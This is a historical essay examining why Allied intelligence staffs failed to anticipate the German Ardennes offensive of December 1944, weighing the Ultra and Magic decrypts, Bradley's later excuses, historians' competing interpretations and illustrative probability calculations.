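When Pogue began writing the history of the Ardennes in 1946 and 1947, the army gave him a full-time assistant to read the intelligence reports of every unit, from special battalions up to SHAEF, for 1 September to 16 December 1944. The assistant collated the reports to show what the staffs knew at intervals of a week to ten days. Pogue found it "astonishing" how much they had learned from prisoners, air reconnaissance, patrols, spies and people living near the Ardennes, and how good a picture it gave. But because none of it came from Ultra, he said, the staffs tended to think there was no great build-up and to explain the evidence in other ways.

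He gave the NSA audience examples. The staffs assumed that the German units arriving in the Ardennes were replacing others, although some of the earlier arrivals were staying. They also read German orders to save petrol as a sign of shortage. In October, evidence of a new panzer army caused little alarm because the Allies were planning their own attack south of Cologne for about mid-December. They supposed that the Germans knew about it and were building a reserve to meet it.

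Pogue tied only the misreading of the petrol orders directly to Ultra. He said the staffs misread them because they believed Ultra would have revealed an imminent attack. The other two mistakes could have happened without Ultra, since the Americans were themselves using the Ardennes to break in new divisions, and the German cover story explained the new army. Pogue also listed other causes, including the belief that the war was nearly over.

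Pogue's collation is limited as evidence about Ultra. The reports went to readers who were not cleared for Ultra, so their writers could not mention decrypts or the lack of them. The reports can show what the other sources offered, but hardly how much weight an officer gave to the lack of warning from Ultra when he judged those sources. Pogue and his assistant also knew where the Germans had attacked, which made the relevant reports easier to find.

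Pogue was alert to this problem in others. Dickson once visited him with charts of the air targets First Army had identified, to prove that he had spotted the German supply buildup for the offensive. Pogue noticed that the charts showed nearly as many first-priority targets farther north, where no attack came.

According to Military History Now, Lyman Kirkpatrick, an intelligence officer in Bradley's army group, later wrote that 70 per cent of the best information came from combat intelligence, meaning aerial scouts, the Resistance and prisoners. If that is roughly right, the staffs were not working from Ultra alone, and they had a great deal to lose if a lack of warning from Ultra led them to discount their other sources.

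### How much silence should count

Suppose an officer, before looking at Ultra, puts the chance of a major German offensive at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4 (an invented figure). He then learns that the decrypts contain no warning. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, he multiplies his odds by the probability of finding no warning if an attack is coming, divided by the probability of finding no warning if no attack is coming.

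For simplicity, this calculation assumes that Ultra never gives a false alarm, so it is always silent when no attack is coming. If Ultra would detect 90 per cent of offensives, silence is 0.1 times as likely before an attack as when none is coming. Silence then lowers the odds of an attack from 1:4 to 1:40, or the probability from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If Ultra would detect only 30 per cent of offensives, the ratio is 0.7, and the probability falls only to about 15 per cent.

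The officer might also learn that German radio traffic has dropped, which is different evidence from the lack of a warning in the messages that Bletchley could read. If such a drop is three times as likely before an attack as at other times, he should triple his odds, which raises the chance of an attack to about 43 per cent.

| Assumption | Odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by | Chance of an attack, starting from 20% |
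|---|---|---|
| Ultra would catch 90% of offensives | 0.1 | About 2% |
| Ultra would catch 30% of offensives | 0.7 | About 15% |
| Radio silence is three times likelier before an attack | 3 | About 43% |

The first assumption was reasonable in the summer of 1944. By November the Allies were reading little of the traffic in the main army key in the west, and something like the second assumption was closer to the truth, though nobody could have measured it. In these terms, Bradley's complaint is that his staff were still using the summer figure in December.

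The third assumption is more doubtful. Bletchley's traffic analysts had already recorded silences that autumn that meant only that a formation was moving, and the use of landlines reduced radio traffic whether or not an attack was coming. If German radio went quiet in half of all ordinary fortnights, a silence could be at most twice as likely before an attack as at other times, and the officer's estimate could not rise above 33 per cent. A silence would justify real alarm only if it were of a kind that rarely occurred without an attack.

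The difference between 2 and 15 per cent becomes more important when other evidence comes in. Suppose that each of Pogue's three signs (the arriving units, the petrol orders and the new panzer army) was twice as likely if Germany was preparing an offensive, and that each was independent of the others. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by eight. An officer who had started from 2 per cent would now put the chance of an attack at about 14 per cent, while one who had started from 15 per cent would put it at about 59 per cent. A mistaken belief about what Ultra could detect would therefore have reduced the effect of evidence from every other source, even on a staff that ignored none of it.

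The calculation assumes that the three signs are evidence of an attack. If the staffs thought that a reserve for defending the Rhine would produce exactly the same signs, the signs would not change the odds of an attack, whatever the officer believed about Ultra. The German cover story worked this way, and it would have misled a staff that had never heard of Ultra.

### Did Bradley find a convenient excuse?

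Van Doren, a defence analyst, points out that Bradley blamed Ultra only after its existence became public. Until then he had accepted responsibility for the surprise and defended the thin line in the Ardennes as a calculated gamble. The new explanation shifted the blame to his intelligence staffs.

The timing does not prove much, because secrecy would have kept Bradley from mentioning Ultra in his first memoir (1951), whatever he thought of it. The same secrecy bound Sibert, who could only hint to Pogue about the lost source.

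A better reason to doubt Bradley is that he used Ultra himself. Van Doren describes the daily routine at 12th Army Group from the report by Murnane and Orr (1945), in *Use of Ultra at 12th Army Group*. Bradley attended a briefing at 9.45 every morning that began with the last 24 hours of Ultra. The head of the intelligence branch then explained what all the sources together showed about the enemy, and Bradley gave his own view of the situation and asked for comments. He therefore knew as well as Sibert what Ultra did and did not show, so if the staffs relied on it too much, he did too.

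### Had Ultra dried up?

Bradley also claimed that the Germans' use of landlines had left Ultra with little material. Van Doren disputes this, citing Ralph Bennett, a Hut 3 duty officer who later wrote *Ultra in the West*. Bennett counted more than 11,000 signals sent to the field commands between 1 October 1944 and 31 January 1945. About half concerned the western front, an average of 40 to 50 a day, and Van Doren concludes that the traffic had not dried up.

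The signal count is less decisive than it looks because it does not separate out the 76 days before the attack. The other 47 of the 123 days fall on or after 16 December, when the Germans had broken their radio silence and were advancing away from their landlines. The count also combines traffic from different German services, so air force and railway messages could have kept it high even while the army's own messages stayed unread.

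The steady flow of Ultra signals may have made over-reliance more likely. If Ultra had stopped altogether, every headquarters would have noticed and looked harder at its other sources. A staff that received several dozen signals a day about its front had less reason to suspect that it was missing something important.

### Three headquarters and their use of Ultra

Van Doren mainly argues that the way the headquarters worked made exclusive reliance on Ultra impossible. A decrypt often meant little until someone compared it with other evidence, and Murnane and Orr's section at 12th Army Group existed to do this. He says that over-reliance "was held in check by the nature of the raw Ultra decodes". This is convincing for the messages that arrived, because officers had to consult other sources to understand them. But the charge against the staffs concerns what they concluded from the absence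 of a warning, which an officer could notice without consulting other sources.

Third Army's intelligence chief, Colonel Koch, did not let his order-of-battle officer see Ultra. The officer worked out the German dispositions from all the other sources, and Koch then compared the result with the decrypts. On 9 December, Koch gave Patton a special briefing on the German forces gathering in the Eifel, and Patton authorised limited planning in case they attacked. At Bradley's headquarters, by contrast, the order-of-battle chief used Ultra to shape the summaries, and the estimate of 12 December described the German army as being worn down.

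This contrast supports Bradley's complaint better than anything in his memoir, but it is only one comparison, and the two headquarters differed in more than their methods. Patton, for example, was preparing to attack just south of the Ardennes, and German divisions in the Eifel threatened his flank.

First Army, which held the sector, fits the theory badly. Pogue says that Dickson disliked any intelligence from outside his own headquarters. He resisted having OSS officers, and he made the Ultra representative an ordinary member of his staff, often with other work to do. Van Doren says that until early December Dickson personally presented the decrypts to Hodges, unsorted and without comment. Pogue thought that First Army might have been surprised even if Ultra had been available.

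On 10 December, Dickson also predicted an all-out counter-attack, although no decrypt had announced one. He evidently did not treat the lack of a decrypt as proof that an offensive was impossible. He expected the attack too far north, but over-reliance on Ultra does not explain that mistake.

Senior commanders had also disregarded Ultra in September. On 5 September 1944, Bletchley sent a decrypt that named Arnhem as part of an area where German panzer divisions were to rest and refit, and a second message confirmed it the next day. As HistoryNet recounts, Montgomery's headquarters failed to draw the right conclusion, even though the Dutch underground soon reported SS armour near the town. Operation Market Garden went ahead on the 17th, and British airborne troops landed close to the German armour. Commanders who had discounted Ultra when it conflicted with their plans accepted the lack of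 warning from it in December, when that suited them, which suggests that they relied on it selectively.

### The Peel Marshes annex

Bradley also claimed that nobody in intelligence had imagined an attack prepared in silence. Van Doren found a document from Bradley's own headquarters that contradicts this. On 27 October two German divisions, the 9th Panzer and the 15th Panzer Grenadier, attacked across the Peel Marshes, a region of canals and drainage ditches between Eindhoven and Venlo in the Netherlands. The ground was hardly suitable for tanks. The Germans surprised an American armoured division on Montgomery's eastern flank and advanced five miles in two days on a ten-mile front.

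On 17 November, Sibert's staff added a special annex on the attack to their regular report. They wrote that in the long nights and poor flying weather, the enemy could gather two divisions and up to fifty tanks close to the American lines "without any of our sources becoming aware of it", then attack out of the morning fog with less than half an hour's notice. They recommended alert listening posts, aggressive patrols and quick reporting of all information to the next headquarters. They added that because the Germans had chosen a swamp for two good mobile divisions, they could not be trusted to attack "according to the 'book'".

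Four weeks before the Ardennes attack, Bradley's staff had therefore written about the possibility of an undetected build-up on unlikely ground. The annex went to readers without clearance, so the staff could not openly count Ultra among "our sources". But cleared officers at 12th Army Group checked what went into its reports, and they would probably not have let the sentence through if Ultra had given warning of the attack.

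The annex is weaker evidence about a much larger offensive. Suppose, again for illustration, that Bletchley had a one-in-ten chance of noticing any particular division on its way to the front. If the chances were independent, it would miss both divisions in a pair 81 per cent of the time, but all of thirty divisions only about 4 per cent of the time. An officer could therefore accept everything in the annex and still feel sure that he would hear about a major offensive. He would be wrong to treat the divisions as separate chances of detection, because the same ban kept all of them off the air.

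Bradley's critics also reject the claim that Ultra gave no advance warning. HistoryNet calls it a legend, and Van Doren lists 29 decrypts, or groups of decrypts, about the German preparations between 18 September and 15 December. If these amounted to a warning, the staffs misinterpreted Ultra, regardless of how much they relied on it.

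## The view that Ultra gave warnings and they were misread

After the archives opened, Ralph Bennett, the former Hut 3 duty officer, reexamined the signals for *Ultra in the West*. In a passage that Van Doren quotes, he wrote that the signals provided "ample grounds for questioning the prevailing view" that the Germans would stay quiet until the next big Allied attack. He thought commanders should have kept the danger in mind. He does not claim in that passage that any decrypt named the Ardennes or gave a date. Van Doren goes further, writing that Ultra and Magic "did provide specific warning".

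Allied staffs already knew that Germany was building an armoured reserve, and they expected it to counter-attack once American troops had crossed the Roer. Bennett and Van Doren think the decrypts should have made the staffs suspect an offensive, which the Germans would launch on a date they chose, whatever the Americans did. But even if a decrypt looked ominous after 16 December, it supported that suspicion only if the Germans were more likely to send such a message when planning an offensive than when planning a counter-attack.

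### Sixth Panzer Army

Van Doren lists the decrypts by date, with page references to Bennett's book. In the first, dated 18 September, the SS operations staff ordered four SS panzer divisions and three heavy tank battalions to rest and refit under the new Sixth Panzer Army. Hitler had ordered the army's creation five days earlier. By 25 September the Panzer Lehr Division, a strong army formation, had joined the Sixth Panzer Army, and Bletchley knew where all the units were resting.

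Germany had to rebuild these divisions after Normandy, whatever it planned to do with them. Van Doren thinks the choice of commander revealed their purpose, because Sepp Dietrich was one of the earliest Nazis and had a reputation as a driving, tenacious leader. But an army made up mainly of SS divisions was likely to get a senior SS general anyway, and Dietrich had spent the summer on the defensive in Normandy.

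Decrypts of 22 October were more revealing, showing that the army came directly under the armed forces high command and that Hitler had personally ordered its refit. This could also have meant a defensive reserve, since he had kept armoured divisions under the high command before the Normandy landings too. But it contradicted the Allied belief that the cautious Rundstedt was deciding how to use the German army. An officer who took these decrypts seriously would have asked what Hitler would do with his best armour, since he was much more likely than Rundstedt to gamble with it.

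### Trains and fighters

In November Bletchley tracked the army's move across the Rhine, largely through messages of the German state railway. On 3 November the messages revealed the movement of 41 trains for one infantry division and 28 for another formation. A week later they showed Sixth Panzer Army's headquarters and the 12th SS Panzer Division moving to the west bank. The transport authorities demanded punctuality because the 2nd SS Panzer Division was 36 hours behind schedule and Panzer Lehr was 24 hours behind. By 27 November an SS corps headquarters south-west of Cologne had taken command of seven armoured divisions.

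All this fitted the cover story, because an army defending Cologne from the west bank would also have to cross the Rhine. On 5 November Army Group B asked for fighters to protect troop trains unloading around Cologne. Some thirty similar requests followed over the next 45 days, and the places to be protected moved south until they were directly east of the Ardennes. That shift could have been a clue, but the 45 days end on 20 December, after the attack had begun, and Van Doren does not say how far south the requests had moved before it. On 2 December Army Group B asked urgently for cover in the Moselle valley, south of the Eifel. Troops travelling that way could have been going to the Eifel or to the Saar, where Patton had been attacking since early November.

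The Luftwaffe was meanwhile gathering fighters in the Rhineland. On 16 November its ground command there asked airfields for daily reports on the aircraft they could service for the *Jägeraufmarsch*, or fighter assembly. Ultra analysts knew the term, because the Germans had used it in messages about the Allied build-up before the Normandy landings. Germany had just been withdrawing fighters from its fronts for a "Big Blow" against the bombers over its cities, and the assembly reversed that plan. According to a message of 23 November, the assembly was complete. The new units neither protected the troop trains nor joined the fighting on the western front. In one week in December, the number of fighters in the Rhineland command rose from 168 to 340.

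Antony Beevor's history of the battle, from which the blogger johnshaplin reproduces a chapter, describes more air force decrypts. On 31 October a fighter wing quoted an order from Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that all fighters must be convertible to fighter-bombers within 24 hours. On 14 November fighter units in the west received orders to remove their badges and unit markings. In early December the Luftwaffe summoned its fighter commanders to a conference, and soon afterwards moved a specialised ground-attack wing from the eastern front to the west.

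These messages pointed to a large operation in support of ground troops. But a counter-attack on the Roer would also have needed that support, and a commander planning one would also have kept his fighters out of the November battles. The scale of the assembly is some evidence for an offensive, since it left German cities more exposed to bombers, and Hitler was less likely to accept that for a limited counter-attack.

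Some messages mentioned special plans without explaining them. A decrypt of 26 October gave Hitler's order for a special force for a "special undertaking in the west", whose volunteers had to know English and American idiom. On 8 November an air force command in Holland wanted extra fuel for a "special contingency known to you". On 1 December the Luftwaffe cancelled courses for political officers because of an "impending special operation". Beevor suspects that nobody seized on this last message because the Nazis used the word "special" so often. The order for English speakers was the most informative, because men who could pass as Americans would be most useful behind American lines. However, Germany might have wanted them only for sabotage.

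According to HistoryNet, the decrypts about fuel and ammunition behind the Ardennes could only mean a major operation there. But it gives no dates for them, and Van Doren's list contains no such message. The Eifel group in the German cover story would also have needed supplies.

### Photographs of the Meuse

On 24 November Army Group B urgently asked the Luftwaffe to reconnoitre two areas. One lay between Eupen and Malmedy, where Sixth Panzer Army would make its main effort. The other ran from Prüm, in the Eifel, west to Houffalize in Belgium, along the route that the 116th Panzer Division would take. Army Group B repeated the request almost daily for three weeks. From 29 November it also asked daily for reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings from Liège to Givet. On 8 December the Luftwaffe gave such missions to the Arado 234, a new jet that Allied fighters could hardly catch, although it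 also needed the jets to photograph ports and airfields.

Eupen was just behind the American front near Aachen, so a general preparing a counter-attack there might well have asked about it. He might also have watched the Meuse bridges for reinforcements, but Allied troops on their way to the Roer would have crossed at Liège or farther north, around Maastricht. A German commander had little reason to study the crossings between Liège and Givet every day unless he hoped to reach them. That stretch of the river runs through Huy, Namur and Dinant, behind the Ardennes.

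These requests are the best evidence in the list for Bennett's view. They indicated a direction as well as a purpose, and Army Group B made them so often that missing one message did not matter. They would be weaker evidence if the Germans were asking for photographs of every crossing in Belgium and the Netherlands. Van Doren's list does not show whether they were, because he chose only decrypts that counted against a purely defensive plan.

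### The last two weeks

On 2 December a Luftwaffe signal showed twelve formations on the move, including the Führer Escort Brigade, an enlarged version of Hitler's personal guard. Van Doren, citing Bennett, thinks the brigade's appearance had to mean an offensive. It shows at least that Hitler cared a great deal about the coming battle, but he might have sent his guard to defend the Ruhr, without which Germany could hardly go on fighting.

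The same day, the high command ordered 1,000 trucks from Italy to Sixth Panzer Army. Van Doren gives this order less weight, though it may be the better clue. A force defending the land just west of the Rhine would fight close to its railheads, but one advancing into Belgium would need trucks to carry fuel and ammunition forward.

Sources disagree about when Bletchley learned that the SS formations were keeping radio silence. The blog copy of Beevor's chapter gives 1 December. Van Doren, citing a page in Bennett, gives 10 December and identifies the source as a message from Jagdkorps II, a Luftwaffe fighter command. The later date is more credible because it rests on an identifiable message. The blog copy also contains many typing errors, and a typist could easily have turned 10 into 1. The SS may have gone quiet some days before the message, since it described a silence already in force.

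The silence looks like the kind that typically precedes an attack. Van Doren stresses that the Americans were not making a major assault at the time, so the SS divisions had no battle to prepare for unless they meant to start one. The argument is reasonable, but an armoured reserve might also keep quiet to hide from Allied aircraft, and silences earlier in the autumn had accompanied ordinary moves.

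### What Hitler and Ribbentrop told Oshima

The clearest statements of German intentions came through Magic. Oshima, the Japanese ambassador, met Hitler on 4 September 1944. According to Oshima's report, Hitler said he would first steady the front with a counter-attack by Army Group G, then open a large offensive in the west once he had rebuilt the air force and raised a new army of more than a million men. Oshima asked when, and Hitler replied "at the beginning of November". Hilles placed their last talk in August, but Van Doren and Beevor both give the September date, and Van Doren cites the numbered American summary that carried the decrypt on 8 September.

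Part of this soon proved true. Army Group G held the front south of the Ardennes, and *The Winter Counteroffensives* records that in September the Germans tried and failed to roll back the southern flank of Bradley's army group. By late November, Bletchley could also see the German air force gathering in the west. But early November had passed without an offensive, and Hitler's talk of an army of a million men sounded like a boast.

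On 15 November Oshima saw Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, and asked whether Hitler's plans had changed. Ribbentrop said they had not and that they still rested "primarily on an offensive in the West", but he could not give the time or the method. Oshima suggested that wearing the Allies down by defending might be wiser. "Absolutely not!" Ribbentrop answered, because Hitler believed that Germany could not win by defence alone. The Americans circulated a summary of the conversation on 20 November and the full text three days later.

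Oshima added his own analysis on 21 November, and the Americans had deciphered it by the 24th. He thought Germany's leaders would have to open "a road of blood" in one direction or another because the front was almost back at the country's pre-war borders. He suggested that their chance might come after they had repulsed the current Allied offensive. He guessed the order of events correctly but did not say definitely that the attack would come in the west.

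Hitler and Ribbentrop had reason to exaggerate, because Germany needed Japan to keep fighting and an ally that expected a great offensive was less likely to despair. They might also have called a large counter-attack an offensive. But Ribbentrop had rejected a defensive strategy when Oshima gave him an easy chance to endorse one, and he described the offensive as Germany's choice, not a response to an Allied move. Two months earlier, Marshall had described Oshima's reports as the main basis for judging Hitler's intentions.

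### Which messages pointed to an offensive?

The table gives rough judgements of how well each item fits the two possible plans. The dates for diplomatic messages are when the Americans circulated them.

| Date in 1944 | Evidence | If Germany planned a counter-attack | If Germany planned an offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Hitler tells Oshima of an offensive in the west | Possible, as a boast | Likely |
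| 18 September | Sixth Panzer Army refits | Expected | Expected |
| 22 October | Hitler controls the army personally | Likely | Expected |
| 3 to 27 November | Armoured divisions cross the Rhine by rail | Expected | Expected |
| 16 to 23 November | Fighters assemble in the Rhineland | Likely, perhaps in smaller numbers | Expected |
| 20 to 24 November | Ribbentrop repeats the plan for an offensive | Possible | Likely |
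| From 24 November | Requests to reconnoitre Eupen–Malmedy and Prüm–Houffalize | Possible | Expected |
| From 29 November | Requests to reconnoitre the Meuse from Liège to Givet | Unlikely | Expected |
| 2 December | Führer Escort Brigade moves west, and trucks leave Italy | Possible | Likely |
| 10 December | SS formations keep radio silence | Possible | Expected |

Most of the messages that fit both plans about equally well concern the movements of Sixth Panzer Army. No number of such messages would have helped analysts tell the plans apart. Oshima's reports and the reconnaissance requests distinguished them best, and the radio silence helped somewhat.

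An invented example shows how much this might have mattered. Suppose an officer in September was sure that the reserve would attack, but thought a counter-attack nine times as likely as an offensive, so that he put the chance of an offensive at 10 per cent. If Oshima's reports were twice as likely before an offensive as before a counter-attack, they would raise that chance to 18 per cent. Reconnaissance requests that were four times as likely would raise it to 47 per cent, and radio silence that was twice as likely would raise it to 64 per cent by 10 December.

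The result depends most on the reconnaissance requests. An officer who thought the Germans were merely watching for reinforcements might have considered the requests only 1.5 times as likely if an offensive was coming, and would have ended at 40 per cent. Either figure would have justified a closer look at the Eifel, but neither amounts to the "specific warning" that Van Doren describes. The only date these messages gave for an offensive, Hitler's early November, had passed before the reconnaissance requests began, and only those requests pointed clearly to a place.

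### What the staffs made of it

Bradley's staff did consider an offensive. Their summary of 21 November, which Van Doren quotes, described the Germans as "holding [their] punch and awaiting developments". The staff reasoned that if ordinary infantry and local reserves could contain the American attack, the enemy would not have to use Sixth Panzer Army for defence and could launch a major counter-offensive. They expected it east of Aachen, once the American attacks had lost momentum and supplies were running low, and they thought the Germans unlikely to move the army elsewhere.

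Less than two weeks later the first half of this forecast had come true. The summary for the week ending 2 December recorded that the enemy had contained the First and Ninth Armies without committing any of his four SS panzer divisions, and that German reinforcements now seemed to be going farther south. But the staff gave more weight to heavy German losses near Aachen, and ten days later their estimate described an enemy close to collapse. "Misread" only partly describes this headquarters' error, because the staff had interpreted the decrypts about Sixth Panzer Army sensibly in November and then failed to follow their own reasoning in December.

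Earlier false alarms may have made the staffs less willing to predict an offensive. On 12 November First Army's summary described a race between the German preparations and the coming American attack, and forecast that the enemy "will stake all on an offensive in the west". The American attack began four days later, but no German offensive came. Hitler's date of early November had passed too. Both forecasts were right about the plan but wrong about the timing, because the Germans were running late. An officer in December could easily have concluded that the forecasts were wrong altogether.

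### Messages that arrived late

Hinsley often agrees with Bennett. In his 1992 lecture he listed the Ardennes among the setbacks that the Allies might have avoided "if Ultra had been more carefully considered". His official history is more qualified, according to Tony Comer, the former GCHQ historian who blogs as siginthistorian. Comer reports three reservations. Analysts at the commands had little material besides Ultra, Bletchley deciphered some messages days after the Germans sent them, and it never circulated one report that Hinsley considered important. Hinsley still concluded that the Allies should have done better, though less forcefully than Bennett.

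Van Doren's own list includes a German message of 5 October, setting out the full refitting programme in the west, that Bletchley did not read until 20 October. Most other entries have a single date, and the list does not say whether that is when the Germans sent the message or when Bletchley read it. Readers who assume that each item reached the generals on the date shown may therefore overestimate how much warning the staffs had.

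A delay of several days would have affected some clues far more than others. The Luftwaffe message of 10 December about the SS would have been useless if Bletchley had taken a week to read it. The requests about the Meuse began on 29 November and continued daily, so an officer could have seen several by early December even if each took a week to read. The Americans deciphered Oshima's Magic messages quickly, his September report within two days and his November analysis within three.

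Delay might also explain an oddity in the Allied estimates. According to Van Doren's list, railway decrypts had shown Sixth Panzer Army's headquarters moving west of the Rhine on 10 November, and by 27 November one of its corps was south-west of Cologne. Yet in December Bradley's headquarters still thought the army might be around Bielefeld, and SHAEF claimed to know only rumours. The decrypts may have come late, the staffs may have overlooked them, or SHAEF's officers may have known more than they wrote, since their estimates had to leave Ultra out. Only overlooking the decrypts would be a failure to use Ultra. Historians could settle the question by comparing the times at which Hut 3 sent the signals with the cleared officers' own working papers, where those survive.

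### Bennett's view from Hut 3

Comer's main objection is to Bennett's method. In *Ultra in the West*, Bennett was frank about his credentials and limits. He had helped to create the archive he was using, he knew how Hut 3 worked, and he worried about hindsight. He admitted that Hut 3 could hardly make mistakes on a grand scale, because it issued no forecasts. This made him cautious, but he still stated his conviction that commanders "more than once seriously mistook the true meaning" of what Hut 3 sent them.

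Comer writes of Bennett's account, "I don't think this will do." Bennett worked only from the Hut 3 signals that the government had released. He had no access to other intelligence in 1944 or when he wrote the book in 1978 and 1979, and he had no experience of combining several sources into an assessment. Comer considers the account partial and designed to show that Hut 3 had produced valuable intelligence, which the commands should have recognised as evidence of preparations for an offensive.

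Whatever Bennett's motives were, the decrypts still show that Army Group B asked about the Meuse. But the criticism weakens his judgement of the commanders, because whether they misread a message depends on what other information they had. For example, the approach of German armour to Cologne looked different to an officer who also knew that the Germans held the Roer dams and that First Army was about to attack towards the Rhine.

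Bennett's method also made the clues easier to see. Hut 3 probably sent the western commands at least 3,000 signals between the beginning of October and the attack, judging by the average Bennett counted. Van Doren lists 29 decrypts or groups of decrypts. A historian who knows the Germans were heading for the Meuse can pick out the messages that mention it, while an officer at the time had to notice them among reports on fuel, losses, airfields and every other sector. But this does not entirely excuse the staffs, because Army Group B's request came every day, and an order-of-battle or air reconnaissance specialist should have noticed that repetition.

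Most of the later items on Van Doren's list come from the Luftwaffe and the railways, so the list is compatible with the *Sixta History*'s finding that army decrypts gave no sign of the offensive. Army Group B had to ask the air force for air cover or photographs, and Bletchley could read air force messages when it could not read the army's. Bletchley therefore saw the army's requests to others but very little of its orders to its own divisions. Pogue's remark that "nothing was coming from Ultra" is too sweeping, but it describes the army's own traffic fairly well.

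### Bletchley's own verdict

It is uncertain whether anyone at Bletchley put the clues together before 16 December. Neil Webster, the traffic analyst who regretted not reporting an unusual radio network to Hut 3, later discussed it with Peter Calvocoressi, head of the Hut 3 section that dealt with the German air force. As Webster remembered it, Calvocoressi comforted him by saying that Hut 3 had already suspected something from increased railway traffic and other signs, but had not told SHAEF because drawing broad conclusions was SHAEF's job.

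This would be important if it were well documented, because it would mean that officers who handled the decrypts every day found them suspicious at the time. But the story comes from one man's memory of another's words, and Webster noted that Calvocoressi's own book gave a different account of the radio network. Bennett, who was also in Hut 3, found no record of what the section had thought about the Ardennes evidence, or even that it had a collective opinion. Comer doubts that a warning would have been welcome anyway, since neither the service ministries nor the commands much wanted Bletchley to interpret the intelligence it produced.

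A written post-mortem survives in the National Archives, titled *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* and dated 28 December 1944. According to the catalogue, its contents were derived from Ultra, and "C", the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, submitted it to the Director of Military Intelligence. The file is among the records of the Government Code and Cypher School, Bletchley's official name. The archive has not digitised it, so most readers who know it have seen only quotations.

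Beevor quotes what he calls the subsequent inquiry into the intelligence failure, which is probably the same report. It found that Luftwaffe messages since the last week of October had shown preparations to bring the bulk of the German air force to airfields in the west. This finding supports Bennett, and the investigators made it within weeks of the attack rather than thirty years later, though by then they knew what the aircraft were for.

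Beevor also quotes the Secret Intelligence Service chief, who found it "a little startling" that the Germans knew the American order of battle better from signals intelligence than the Allies knew the German one from Ultra. The Germans had consistently known the positions of all but two or three of some thirty American divisions in the west. They also knew that new or tired divisions held most of the southern wing of First Army, on a front of about eighty miles. His complaint was about intelligence Ultra had not supplied, whereas the finding about the Luftwaffe was about Ultra evidence the Allies had not acted on.

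## The view that belief in German weakness blinded the staffs

Most of the autumn's decrypts could mean something other than an offensive, and the staffs usually read the ambiguous ones as preparations for a counter-attack. One explanation is that they had already decided that Germany could do little. Cole, in a chapter reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, thinks all the Allied estimates rested on the belief that the enemy could still do something but not much, because he lacked men, aircraft, tanks, fuel and ammunition. The foreword to his book, the U.S. Army's *The Ardennes*, describes the same confidence among ordinary soldiers, who thought the war was nearly won.

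The belief in German weakness dated from September, when the German army in the west seemed to be falling apart. It faded when the Germans held firm at their frontier, and revived when the Allies began to gain ground again in late November. Marshall encountered the belief in early October, when he toured the Ardennes front and asked why so few troops were holding it. According to Van Doren, the commanders replied that the roads could not support an attack and that the German forces were in too bad a state to make one. Van Doren objects that this answer was out of date by December because the Germans had recovered so much.

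### Why Germany looked too weak to attack

The German army had certainly suffered. *Battle of the Bulge* (Barth, 1993), a US Army War College paper, puts its losses in the west since June at nearly half a million men. Cole thinks it probably lost two or three times as many men as the Allies in the November fighting. Allied interrogators took prisoners from "stomach battalions", units formed for soldiers who needed special diets, as a sign that Germany was running out of men.

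Germany was short of good infantry, but it still had nearly ten million men in uniform, and Barth notes that its arms production peaked in the late summer and autumn of 1944. It could equip new divisions, so it formed them from airmen, sailors and newly conscripted civilians. After the attack Eisenhower told Marshall that everyone had been "astonished" that the "Volkssturm" divisions could take the offensive. He evidently meant the new Volksgrenadier infantry divisions, and his confusing them with the Volkssturm, a home guard, suggests that he had expected little of them.

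Germany's oil shortage seemed an even better reason to rule out an offensive. In November alone, Allied heavy bombers aimed 37,096 tons of bombs at German oil production. Ultra seemed to confirm the effect, because low-level units reported fuel shortages almost daily and Luftwaffe units cut their flying hours. Barth says Allied officers concluded that the whole German air force was equally short, and that nobody expected the high command to be saving fuel centrally. But squadrons would also have reported shortages if the high command was hoarding fuel for an offensive, since that would have left them with less. Cole finds that German stocks had fallen, but not as far as the Allies estimated.

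On 12 November, First Army's staff thought the enemy's immediate fuel stocks were "probably ample" but doubted that he could keep up an offensive for long. Such a shortage limits how far an attack can go but does not prevent it from starting.

The Allies also controlled the air, and their staffs expected bad weather to hamper the Germans on the ground. *The Winter Counteroffensives* reports that in early November the staffs thought weather and lack of fuel would prevent anything more serious than a spoiling attack, which is a limited attack meant to disrupt an enemy's preparations. But bad weather would also ground Allied aircraft. Hitler originally wanted to attack in November because he expected rain and fog, and the final date depended on a forecast of poor flying weather, according to Cole's epilogue, also on the Sons of Liberty Museum site.

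Finally, Pogue described the Ardennes roads in his 1980 talk as narrow and winding, and as running north to south when an attacker would need to go west. Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, saw no military objective in the Ardennes itself. In a passage that Deming quotes, he reasoned that the Germans could only be aiming to cross the Meuse, fifty miles away, and would need great strength to do it. Anyone who thought the Germans lacked that strength had no reason to expect an attack there.

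Eisenhower combined most of these arguments in a letter to Marshall on 10 January 1945. He wrote that in early November he and Bradley had discussed a German offensive in the Ardennes and agreed that it would not be worthwhile for Germany. He said they believed that the "Volkssturm" could not attack effectively, that Germany could not keep an offensive supplied in winter, and that the Allies were too strong for the Germans to reach a vital objective. He was writing after the surprise, when he had reason to show that he had considered the danger. If his account is accurate, the two men had considered an attack in the right place about six weeks in advance but dismissed it because they expected it to fail.

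### What the headquarters wrote

The written estimates do not show that the staffs consistently thought Germany was finished.

| Date in 1944 | Headquarters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | SHAEF | Germany will soon have a reserve of armour and parachute troops that could attack, probably in the north |
| Late October | 12th Army Group | The reserve could be powerful by 1 December, and the main danger is a counter-attack against an Allied breakthrough |
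| 12 November | SHAEF | A "truly colossal effort" has produced at least ten armoured and parachute divisions for "a final showdown before the winter" |
| Early December | SHAEF | Tanks are moving towards Bitburg, in the Eifel, but other units seem to be leaving |
| 10 December | SHAEF | Troops are still moving towards the Eifel, and "the procession is not yet ended" |
| 12 December | 12th Army Group | Attrition is wearing the Germans down, and their defences are "thinner, more brittle and more vulnerable" than they look |
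| Mid-December | 21 Army Group | The enemy "cannot stage a major offensive operation" |

In October and November the staffs thought Germany could strike hard, but they expected it to do so mainly in response to an Allied attack. By mid-December Bradley's and Montgomery's headquarters had also lowered their estimates of German strength, although the German reserve had been growing for three months.

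At 12th Army Group, the November offensive may explain the change. Bradley wrote that his armies suffered 64,000 casualties in five weeks, and trench foot disabled another 12,000 men, yet they had not reached the Rhine. Van Doren thinks the summary of 12 December was meant to make these results look good. With little captured ground to show, the staff had an incentive to believe that the offensive was destroying the German army, and heavy German losses made this easy to believe.

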